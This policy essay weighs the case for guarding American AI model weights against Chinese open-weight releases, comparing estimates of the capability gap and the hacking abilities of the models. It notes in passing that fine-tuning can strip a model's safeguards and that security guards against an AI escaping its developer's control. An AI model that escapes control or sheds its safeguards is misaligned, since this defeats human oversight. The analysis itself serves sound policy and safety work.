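# Chinese open-weight AI models and the case for guarding American model weights

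## Model weights, the Chinese releases, and the argument from the national lead

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of them and enough suitable chips can run and alter the model. American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their most capable models private, while several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, release theirs for free. Since January 2025, these Chinese companies have released a series of models that come close to the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given date.

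People who want American companies to guard their model weights more closely often argue that the United States would lose its lead over China if the weights were stolen. This national-lead rationale is separate from the safety rationale, which is that uncontrolled copies of dangerous models could do harm whichever country is ahead. The Chinese releases bear most directly on the national-lead rationale, because a country that can build or download a comparable model has less to gain from stealing one.

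### What weights are and why a copy is cheap

A language model's software cuts the user's text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The model combines those numbers with its own stored numbers, called weights, layer after layer, to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. Training starts with more or less random weights and adjusts them in tiny steps, over a vast body of text, until the model's predictions come close to what people wrote. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. The skills and the refusals are stored in the same file, so someone who has the file can train the refusals away.

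Model weights are far more expensive to produce than to copy. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, described them as the product of everything that makes an advanced model hard to build, including the chips, the data and the improvements in method. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A rival who wants to reproduce such weights has to assemble all these ingredients again. A thief who has copied the weights needs only the model's architecture, which is the layout of the calculation, and inference compute, the chips that run a trained model. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights themselves. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, the $78 million reportedly spent on training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens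 of output.

A thief who takes the weights gets a finished model but only part of the knowledge behind it. The rest consists of algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper to train. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the 2024 RAND report, reports that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold gain each year. Insights also leak more easily than weights. A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, and it has some chance of noticing the theft of a frontier model because the file runs to terabytes. An insight may be short enough to pass on in a conversation. The weights do reveal some of the methods used to make them, but a laboratory that holds one stolen model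 and lacks the methods will find it harder to build the next.

### Open and closed models

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Users can reach a closed model only through its owner's service, such as a chat application or programming interface. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a range from full secrecy to full publication. At the secretive end are models the public cannot use, including unreleased models, which a developer runs internally or for a few vetted users, before or instead of general release. At the other end, a few developers publish their training code and data along with the weights. Most open-weight developers do not, so the common label "open source" is usually wrong for their models.

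The owner of a closed model can watch for misuse, cut off a user or repair a fault for everyone at once, but the developer of an open-weight model gives up these powers on release. Hosting sites can take a file down, which stops casual users, but copies survive elsewhere and nobody can recall them. Fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, is often enough to remove a model's safeguards.

Theft has much the same effect as publication, except that a stolen model may stay with one intelligence service, whereas anyone, including defenders and safety researchers, can download an open-weight model. Stolen models are also, on average, more capable than open ones. Bengio and colleagues add that a stolen model might lack even the mitigations that responsible developers build into a planned open release.

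### Security levels and the record on theft

RAND defined five security levels for protecting model weights, based on which attackers a system can probably stop. SL1 covers amateurs, and SL2 covers professional hackers making an opportunistic or moderate effort. SL3 covers criminal syndicates and disloyal employees. SL4 covers the standard operations of leading state hacking groups, the kind the most capable countries can carry out more than a hundred times a year. SL5 covers the handful of operations those countries give top priority.

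In 2024 RAND judged that no company could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. The experts RAND interviewed agreed on the lower levels but not the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Companies do not publish their security levels. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4. If that is right, the typical laboratory is well short of what RAND thought necessary against a determined state.

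It is uncertain whether any state has already taken frontier weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND counted one case, and arguably a second, in which a developer permanently lost control of one of the most capable models of its time. It cited press reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and a model by the French company Mistral in January 2024. The press described both as leaks rather than espionage.

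The clearest recent case of espionage involved trade secrets. In *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, a brief for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, Mahmood (2026) describes the conviction of Linwei Ding in January 2026. Ding had taken thousands of pages of AI trade secrets from Google in 2022 and 2023, intending to pass them to Chinese companies and China's national AI programme. Mahmood does not report that Ding took weights, but does cite interviews in which employees of American AI companies reportedly said they believed that foreign states regularly steal frontier weights. Nobody has publicly confirmed this.

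The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that no theft has happened. RAND noted that most intruders of the kind states employ remain inside a network for years before anyone finds them, and several national security experts told its researchers that the great majority of such attacks never become public. The employees' belief is also only weak evidence that theft has happened, so neither supports much of a conclusion about how far stolen weights explain China's position.

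### The Chinese releases

In late 2022, Chinese laboratories were behind their American competitors. That October, the United States restricted exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them, and a month later OpenAI launched ChatGPT. In the scramble that followed, many Chinese laboratories at first built on Llama, the open-weight model family of the American company Meta, according to *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025).

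That dependence did not last long. DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, a reasoning model that works through intermediate steps before it answers, in January 2025. R1's quality and low cost surprised investors so much that the chip maker Nvidia suffered the largest one-day loss of market value in American stock market history. Specialists were less surprised because they had followed DeepSeek for some time and already knew some of its methods.

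Alibaba's Qwen family is older than R1 and has spread further. In September 2025 it overtook Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Baidu published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025, although its chief executive had been one of the strongest defenders of closed models in China. By the end of 2025 more than a dozen Chinese organisations were releasing powerful models openly.

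Their terms had loosened as well. In 2024 Alibaba still restricted some sizes of Qwen 2.5 to research, and DeepSeek limited large-scale commercial use of V3. The licences for Qwen3 and R1, both from 2025, permit almost any use, modification or redistribution. The main releases are these:

| Released | Model | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek |
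| 2025 | Qwen3 | Alibaba |
| June 2025 | Ernie 4.5 | Baidu |
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI |
| August 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai |

Four companies published a model between January and November 2025, and three did so between April and August 2026, so the supply does not depend on a single team. Advanced open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, so the supply is not made up of obsolete models either.

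### The national-lead rationale in five premises

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, gave an early and unusually full statement of the national-lead rationale in "Situational Awareness", a book-length essay released on June 4, 2024 (Kannegieter, *AI Timelines and National Security*, 2024). The argument appears mainly in its security chapter, *Lock Down the Labs*. AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario by a group of forecasters, turns the same fear into a story in which China steals the weights of the leading American model. Mahmood's April 2026 brief presents the concern as a policy programme. The argument depends on five premises, though these writers differ in emphasis and none of them lists the premises.

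1. **The United States leads.** Aschenbrenner wrote in Situational Awareness that American AI research was "way ahead" of Chinese and other foreign work on algorithms. By default he expected American laboratories to be years ahead. In a later scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, the fictional Chinese company DeepCent trails by more than six months, "a lifetime in the AI world". Mahmood claims only "a slight lead". The two advocates were not measuring the same thing, since Aschenbrenner was writing about research methods in 2024 and Mahmood about AI development as a whole in 2026. Still, the smaller the lead, the less a thief can take away, and Mahmood begins from a small one.

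2. **The lead is held in weights that China cannot soon match by other means.** For Aschenbrenner, all the money and talent that America puts into AI count for nothing if a rival can copy the resulting file. He was thinking of future models, however. He thought in 2024 that stealing GPT-4 without the underlying recipe would not do much for China, and that algorithmic secrets needed protection sooner. He also made a prediction. American laboratories had stopped publishing their methods, so he expected a few of them to pull far ahead both of other countries and of open models, unless their secrets leaked. That last condition makes the prediction hard to test. A narrow gap in 2026 could mean that he was wrong about how quickly others would catch up, or that he was right about the leaks.

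Mahmood holds a version of the second view. He argues that Chinese developers cannot train state-of-the-art models independently, and that they keep up largely through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. He adds that all Chinese organisations together own about a fifth as much AI computing power as Google. If he is right, China depends on American models. But distillation does not require access to the weights, so China could stay close without stealing them.

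3. **China could put stolen weights to use.** Aschenbrenner's worst case is the theft of a model that can do AI research itself. China, he wrote, could "immediately" set it to work on better models even if it had been far behind until then. This allows nothing for adaptation time, the delay between obtaining a stolen model and using it well. He also thought that China might manage to build more data centres than the United States. In AI 2027, the Chinese state has prepared for the theft by sending its new chips to a single site, which comes to hold 10 percent of the world's AI-relevant computing power, about as much as one top American laboratory. Mahmood, who stresses that China's chips are scattered among dozens of organisations, regards such centralisation as a step that Beijing might yet take. All three thus treat computing power as the thing that China would need besides the file.

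4. **The gain would be decisive.** A decisive advantage is a lead large enough that its holder could prevail over rivals in military or economic terms and keep them from recovering. In Situational Awareness this depends on a chain of events. AI systems take over AI research, progress then speeds up sharply, and the outcome is superintelligence, systems far more capable than any human. At that point, Aschenbrenner wrote, "even months of lead on superintelligence could mean a decisive military advantage". A stolen model would let China start the same process at about the same time. The claim therefore covers one kind of model at one moment, and says little about the theft of an ordinary chatbot. Mahmood writes of a race that America must win and of Chinese military uses of AI, and does not claim that one stolen model would settle the matter.

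5. **Security can prevent the theft at an acceptable cost.** Aschenbrenner compared a country that keeps its edge while its research runs at 90 percent speed with one that loses the edge entirely because rivals steal everything at once. He called the problem a tragedy of the commons: a company that accepts a 10 percent slowdown alone may fall behind its competitors, while the country gains if all of them accept it. The comparison leans on its extremes. By his own accounting, a slowdown of 10 percent pays only if theft would otherwise destroy more than a tenth of the edge, and only if the security works.

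He did not think that companies could protect the weights alone. He reported a security expert's estimate that China would probably succeed even against a private crash programme if it made the theft its first priority, and that only something close to a government project could reduce its chance of success to single digits. The measures he listed include data centres with no internet connection and strict vetting of staff. Mahmood asks only that Congress have the Pentagon impose minimum security standards on all American AI developers.

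More recent work on security supports Aschenbrenner's doubts about what companies can do alone. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than twenty industry leaders, officials and other experts what mattered most. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets came first, ahead of any technical protection. Several of the paper's authors work for companies that sell AI security services, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses and that RAND tried to manage with independent reviewers. The ranking is still a problem for the fifth premise, because a country that relies on deterrence has partly accepted that technical protection will not be enough.

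The argument fails if any of its five premises fails. The first is that America has a lead to lose, and the last is that workable security is possible. The three in between concern the marginal value of a theft, meaning what a thief gains from a stolen model beyond what it already has or will soon have by other means. Training cost is a poor guide to this value. A model that cost $400 million to train may be worth little to a country whose own laboratories will have an equivalent within months, and a great deal to a country that could not build one at all.

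### The safety rationale

The basic safety rationale does not depend on who leads. Whoever steals a dangerous model can strip out its safeguards and use it without oversight, and the model may spread beyond the first thief. Situational Awareness contains this argument alongside the national one. Aschenbrenner feared that terrorists or rogue states would obtain the means to build new weapons, and he counted security as the first line of defence against an AI system that escapes its developer's control. Bengio and colleagues make the point about misuse without mentioning national competition, noting that thieves would face none of the legal, commercial or reputational pressures that restrain a legitimate company. Aschenbrenner also connected the two rationales by arguing that a lead of one or two years would give American developers time to make superintelligence safe, while a lead of one or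 two months would force them to race. That part of the safety case does depend on the size of the lead. The danger from terrorists, rogue states and escaped systems does not depend on it in the same way, though it may depend on what anyone can already download.

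## How far Chinese models are behind, and how the gap is measured

The national-lead rationale depends on the United States being ahead, which it is, but only by months. A capability gap is the time by which one group's best model trails another's on a given measure. Estimates from 2026 range from about three to ten months, mostly because researchers use different tests and compare different models, so an estimate is hard to interpret without knowing how it was measured.

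### Turning test scores into months

The simplest way to measure the gap is to take a new open-weight model's score on an index, find the first closed model that scored at least as high, and count the months between the two releases. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) does this with the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs hundreds of models through the same tests. GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, scored 51. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60. Nobody could yet convert that nine-point lead into months, because no open model had reached 60.

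An index has to combine many benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. A plain average works badly when some tests are much harder than others or when the models have not all taken the same ones. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), borrows a solution from the design of school exams, item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates every student's ability and every question's difficulty together. If a model has capability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the model's probability of solving the task is

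p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

For its May 2026 estimate, CAISI fitted a formula to 35 models and 16 benchmarks in which a model succeeds half the time on a task whose difficulty equals its capability. It gave equal weight to five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On CAISI's scale, 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time. To convert points to months, CAISI plots the scores against release dates and finds when American models had the score that the Chinese model has now.

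The formula assumes that all tasks draw on one underlying ability, so a model that is strong in mathematics and weak in hacking gets a middling score that describes neither skill well.

*How far behind are open models* (Tveit Ihle et al., 2026) measures the gap at many points on each benchmark instead of using a single score. Most of its 17 benchmarks have a threshold at every 5 percent, and the gap at each threshold is the time between the first closed model crossing it and the first open model doing so. OpenAI's o1-preview, released on September 12, 2024, crossed several thresholds that DeepSeek-R1 crossed on January 20, 2025, so each of those counts as a gap of about 4.3 months. The full estimate uses about 110 crossings. The method's weakness is that few benchmarks cover every important model, so someone has to judge whether the first listed model to cross a threshold would really have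 been first. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 made those judgements, and the researchers overruled some of them.

All these methods measure how long ago American models had the capabilities that Chinese models have now, so they cannot show how long Chinese models will take to match today's American ones. If American laboratories made a sudden advance that took Chinese laboratories two years to match, the measured gap would not show the full delay until those two years had passed.

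### Estimates across many skills

The research organisation Epoch AI produces some of the lowest regular estimates of the gap. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The average difference was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated the lag at three months and about 7 points.

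Epoch AI's estimates of the gap are easier to compare in months than in points, because the two editions use different point scales. In October, Epoch likened 7 points to the distance between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, but its May 2026 table puts those two models less than 3 points apart.

Individual scores on the index are also imprecise. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot AI released in April 2026, scored 151.6, with a confidence interval from 148.4 to 159.3. GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 in April 2026, so the interval covers most of OpenAI's gain over those eight months. Some errors probably affect all models alike and cancel out in a comparison, but the average lag over several releases is still more reliable than the lag of any one model.

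CAISI's estimate was twice as large, at about 8 months. That was how far it put DeepSeek V4 Pro behind the frontier when it tested the model in April 2026. It rated the model level with GPT-5 and called it the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. GLM-5.2 did somewhat better two months later. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), its overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months before GLM-5.2.

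Tveit Ihle and colleagues used the same method to measure the gap on public and private benchmarks. They found that the open models of spring 2026 were 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions are not publicly accessible.

### Public and private tests

DeepSeek's own results made V4 Pro about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then some two months old. A model can thus be two months behind on its developer's choice of tests and eight months behind on CAISI's. CAISI's scores for V4 Pro, in percent, show where the disagreement comes from:

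| Benchmark | Access | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (school mathematics) | Public | 96 | 94 | 99 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | Public | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Public | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | Public | 32 | 46 | 71 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Held out | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Held out | 44 | 60 | 78 |

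One objection to a private test is that outsiders cannot check it. The objection is stronger here because CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in the result. When CAISI's parent agency, NIST, announced an earlier round of tests in September 2025, its announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates".

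Public tests have a different weakness, because their questions circulate online and can end up in training data, and developers can tune a model to the kind of question they contain. Held-out tests are less vulnerable to both problems. CAISI also committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. It ran the model on rented servers and checked its set-up for errors by reproducing the GPQA-Diamond score DeepSeek had reported. The best support for CAISI's result is that Tveit Ihle and colleagues, working outside the government, found much the same gap with a different method and mostly different tests.

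Tuning does not explain the whole pattern, however. V4 Pro also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public, though CAISI estimated that score from a subset of the tasks. The mathematics tests show almost no gap partly because all the leading models score close to 100 percent, which leaves little room for a difference.

Private tests may also exaggerate the gap a little. Testers often run Chinese models through third-party hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and faults in the hosting can lower the scores. Tveit Ihle and colleagues also note that OpenAI had access to some of the questions in FrontierMath, a private mathematics benchmark, and that this could have raised the closed models' scores. However, they suspect that the gap in real work is wider than even private benchmarks show, because the large closed laboratories have more varied data and more business customers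 to learn from. They label this as speculation.

Some people claim that the gap has closed. In late June 2026 David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, said that China had an open-weight model "as good as the currently available models from OpenAI and Anthropic", according to Geo News' *Inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). He meant GLM-5.2, which he placed just below Claude Opus 4.8 and level with GPT-5.5. He limited the comparison to "currently available" models at a time when Washington was restricting Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos.

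CAISI's results support Sacks on some public tests. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent on competition mathematics problems, against 97.1 for Opus 4.8 and 100 for GPT-5.5. The results contradict him on PortBench, a held-out test, where GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent, Opus 4.8 scored 60.7 and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0. Z.ai made a similar claim about its model's coding, and CAISI responded that GLM-5.2 was well below even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Z.ai's founder, Tang Jie, was more cautious than Sacks about the most capable models. He said Z.ai could match Anthropic's Fable before the first quarter of 2027, implying that it had not yet done so.

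The case for near-parity became stronger in August with the next model, GLM-5.3. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)* lists its Intelligence Index score as 60, eighth among 181 models. Fable 5 had the same score in June, so the gap on this index could be as short as two months. The comparison is rough because Artificial Analysis changed the index version in between, and because the index relies heavily on public benchmarks, where Chinese models do best.

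### Hacking skill

The evidence is most detailed for hacking, which several government and private evaluators measure separately. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), puts open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. On simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out many steps in sequence, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. UK AISI regards the network result as weaker evidence because there were fewer networks than tasks. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it did not try to maximize their performance.

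Other estimates for models of the same period are close. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's hacking skill similar to that of Opus 4.6, a lag of four months. In 4o4-ai's *Import AI 452*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarizes a study that graded tasks by how long human experts need for them and put GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model, 5.7 months behind the closed frontier. The security company Irregular ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers for *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. The model did best on short, bounded tasks and less well on long attack scenarios and open-ended searches for new flaws, which fits the difference UK AISI found.

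All of this evidence concerns models released before or shortly after a large jump at the frontier. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) describes how Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and withheld it from general sale. UK AISI counted the advance of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 among the largest it had seen in hacking, and warned that its estimate of a 4 to 7 month gap could not be used to predict whether open models would match that advance.

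Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the two institutes first had the model attack a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven.

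The second test, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can build working attacks from 41 recent flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The most serious result is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 achieved this on none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable American models averaged 20. When progress comes in jumps like this, a model a few months behind can fail every time at an attack that the leading models complete about half the time.

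The assessment was preliminary and used few tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model. UK AISI and CAISI ran the American models with their outer layer of safeguards turned off, so the results compare the models' abilities, not what an ordinary customer could get from them. The simulated network had no defenders, so finishing the attack shows that a model can break into small, poorly protected systems, but not how well it would do against better-protected ones.

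A month later, GLM-5.3 came much closer to the frontier. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained the model on hacking exercises and judged it so capable that it held back the weights for two weeks after the announcement on August 14. GLM-5.3 scored higher than Fable 5 on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, with 84.5 percent. CAISI rated it the most cyber-capable open-weight model in its own assessment, published on September 17 and quoted in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

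Anthropic, where Fasano and colleagues work, ran its own tests. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, while Mythos Preview did so in 56. Chance could easily produce a difference of six. On an internal benchmark, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4 of 100 tasks on which GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had never succeeded. Working with human researchers, it also found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer.

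Anthropic competes with Z.ai and could profit if customers or regulators came to see a free Chinese model with weak safeguards as dangerous. But a company gains little by announcing that a cheaper rival has nearly matched its own model. Epoch AI, which does not sell a competing model, also found GLM-5.3 formidable. Its *Open-weight models* lists an experiment in which GLM-5.3 used Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

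The ExploitBench results come from different testing methods, so they are not all directly comparable. UK AISI and CAISI found that the best American models achieved code execution on nearly half of the tasks, while Anthropic found that Mythos Preview built a complete attack in 14 percent of attempts. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), pools the partial successes from three revisions of each task and averages them. The jump from Kimi K3's zero to GLM-5.3's 50 may therefore be partly due to the set-up. The near-tie between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview is more reliable because Anthropic tested both.

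Z.ai is still behind even though GLM-5.3 nearly ties with Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview more than four months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, and nearly five months before the GLM-5.3 weights were due. Anthropic must have had its model internally for longer. On a hacking index that Epoch published in October 2026, GLM-5.3 matches closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier. This longer lag is probably the better guide to hacking in general, because Anthropic's ExploitBench result covers attacks on a single piece of software.

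### Why the estimates differ

Epoch, UK AISI, and Tveit Ihle and colleagues compare open models with closed ones, whatever their country, while CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons could give different answers, because OpenAI has published the weights of gpt-oss and Alibaba has kept Qwen3-Max closed. So far the answers have been nearly the same. When Tveit Ihle and colleagues counted only Chinese open models, the result was basically the same from July 2024 onwards. Before that, when Meta's Llama led the open models, the Chinese gap was notably larger. If a Chinese company began keeping its best model closed, the open-closed gap would overstate the American lead.

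The gap also varies by skill. GLM-5.2 was six months behind overall and four months behind in hacking. On Epoch's test of visual reasoning, which uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, open models trailed by about seven months. GLM-5.3 accepts only text, so a test with pictures would exclude it. A thief's interest in American weights would depend on the gap in the skill it wanted, and an average over five fields may not match the gap in any of them.

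The largest omission from these estimates is unreleased models. CAISI's May 2026 chart covers only publicly released models, so it does not count Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April for vetted users, towards the frontier. CAISI's July table for GLM-5.2 does include Mythos Preview, which scored 80.1 percent on PortBench against GLM-5.2's 41.7. Epoch's May table lists one unreleased system from Google DeepMind but gives no score for it. American laboratories use new models internally before they sell them, so a gap counted from release dates leaves out part of their lead. Chinese laboratories do this too, and their internal models are even harder for outsiders to see. A spy inside an American laboratory's network might find models that none of these estimates include.

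Smaller differences between estimates come from timing and settings. The gap grows by a day every day until the next Chinese release and then drops, so an estimate made just after a release shows a smaller gap than one made just before. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5 to 10 percent without an instruction that Z.ai recommends.

### The gap since DeepSeek-R1

| Models | Measure | Comparison | Gap in months | Source |
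|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | Thresholds first crossed by o1-preview | Open and closed | About 4.3 | Tveit Ihle and colleagues |
| January to September 2025 | Hacking | Open and closed | 6 to 10 | UK AISI |
| Up to October 2025 | Epoch index | Open and closed | 3 | Epoch AI |
| January to May 2026 | Epoch index | Open and closed | 4 | Edwards and Emberson |
| Spring 2026 | Public benchmarks | Open and closed | 4 to 6 | Tveit Ihle and colleagues |
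| Spring 2026 | Private benchmarks | Open and closed | 8 to 10 | Tveit Ihle and colleagues |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Five fields | China and America | 8 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | All fields tested | China and America | 6 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking | Open and closed | 4 to 7 | UK AISI |
| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Hacking index | Open and closed | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI |

Only estimates made with the same method can show a trend, and these disagree about whether the gap is growing or shrinking. Epoch's estimate of the average gap rose from three months to four. Tveit Ihle and colleagues found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since, on both public and private benchmarks. UK AISI found that the gap in hacking narrowed from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. Epoch's later figure for GLM-5.3 comes from a different index, so it does not show that the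 gap in hacking has widened again.

CAISI's estimate of the gap fell from eight months for V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2, but the two models come from different companies and were released less than two months apart. CAISI described the American lead in May as tending to be roughly eight months. *China is having another AI moment* (Hindustan Times, June 2026) suggests the lead may be at its smallest in over a year, but is probably still more than four months. Overall, the gap seems to have stayed within a range of months since R1, perhaps a little wider on general tests and, at least until mid-2026, narrower in hacking.

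Starting the comparison at R1 also favors China. OpenAI had introduced a new kind of model with o1-preview, and DeepSeek reproduced the idea within about four months. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* compares open and closed models on a private coding benchmark and finds that DeepSeek did not fully catch up.

The gap can stay the same while both sides improve a great deal. In tests by CAISI, R1 solved 25 percent of the software problems in SWE-Bench Verified, Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) solved 56 percent, and DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) solved 74 percent. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow. China can therefore do far more with its own models than it could in January 2025, even if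 it is no closer to the frontier.

The first premise still holds, though no public measure shows a lead of even one year, let alone the years that Aschenbrenner expected. Mahmood's "slight lead" is a better description. Yet on several measures the lead is about as long as the one in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where it matters so much because the fictional AI systems improve so quickly. Whether such a lead is worth stealing depends on what American laboratories have that China could not build or download within the same few months.

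## What China would gain from a theft that it does not already have

The second premise of the national-lead rationale is that America's lead consists of weights that China cannot soon match without theft. Chinese laboratories have been matching American models within months of release, so a theft would mainly save China time, which can be measured in months.

### Counting the months gained

Suppose a thief sets out today to steal a model that its American developer will release in three months. If Chinese laboratories match American models four months after release, China will have an equivalent of its own in seven months. Stealing the file and getting it to work takes the thief two months. The theft then gives China the capability five months early. In general:

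months gained = capability gap + months by which the stolen model is ahead of public release − months lost to stealing and adapting it

| Illustrative case | Capability gap | Months ahead of release | Months lost | Months gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model, narrow gap | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Unreleased model, narrow gap | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Released model, wide gap | 8 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Unreleased model, wide gap | 8 | 3 | 2 | 9 |

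All the inputs are illustrative. The two gaps are close to real estimates. Epoch AI found a gap of four months on its index, and *How far behind are open models* gives 8 to 10 months for private benchmarks. The other inputs are round numbers.

The result can be negative. If the model has already been on sale for three months when the theft begins, the second input is minus three. With a four-month gap and a two-month delay, China would have its own equivalent a month before the stolen copy was ready. A thief who takes a released model also starts using it later than ordinary American customers. To get ahead of them, the thief has to steal the model and put it to use before the developer releases it.

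Some models are only partly released. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, has those safeguards lifted. A thief with the weights could get the abilities of Mythos 5, including hacking abilities that the public can't use through Fable 5.

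The measure holds only if Chinese laboratories keep catching up at their past speed and the thief has the chips to run the model. It also compares the stolen model with China's published ones, so if a Chinese laboratory has an internal model two months ahead of its public releases, and the state can use it, every figure in the last column falls by two months.

### What the count leaves out

An intruder in a laboratory's network could take much more than one model. *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026) lists algorithms and the practical know-how that people rarely write down among the things China may want to steal. Andrew Lohn, who leads a research team on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, gave this testimony in April 2026 to a commission that advises Congress on China.

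Lohn illustrates tacit knowledge with the machine that prints the finest circuits on chips. Stolen blueprints are not enough to build one, and keeping it running takes decades of engineers' experience. He thinks such know-how will become easier to steal as companies reorganise their work around AI and put more of it into digital form. Unlike stolen weights, a stolen training method keeps its value after China has an equivalent model.

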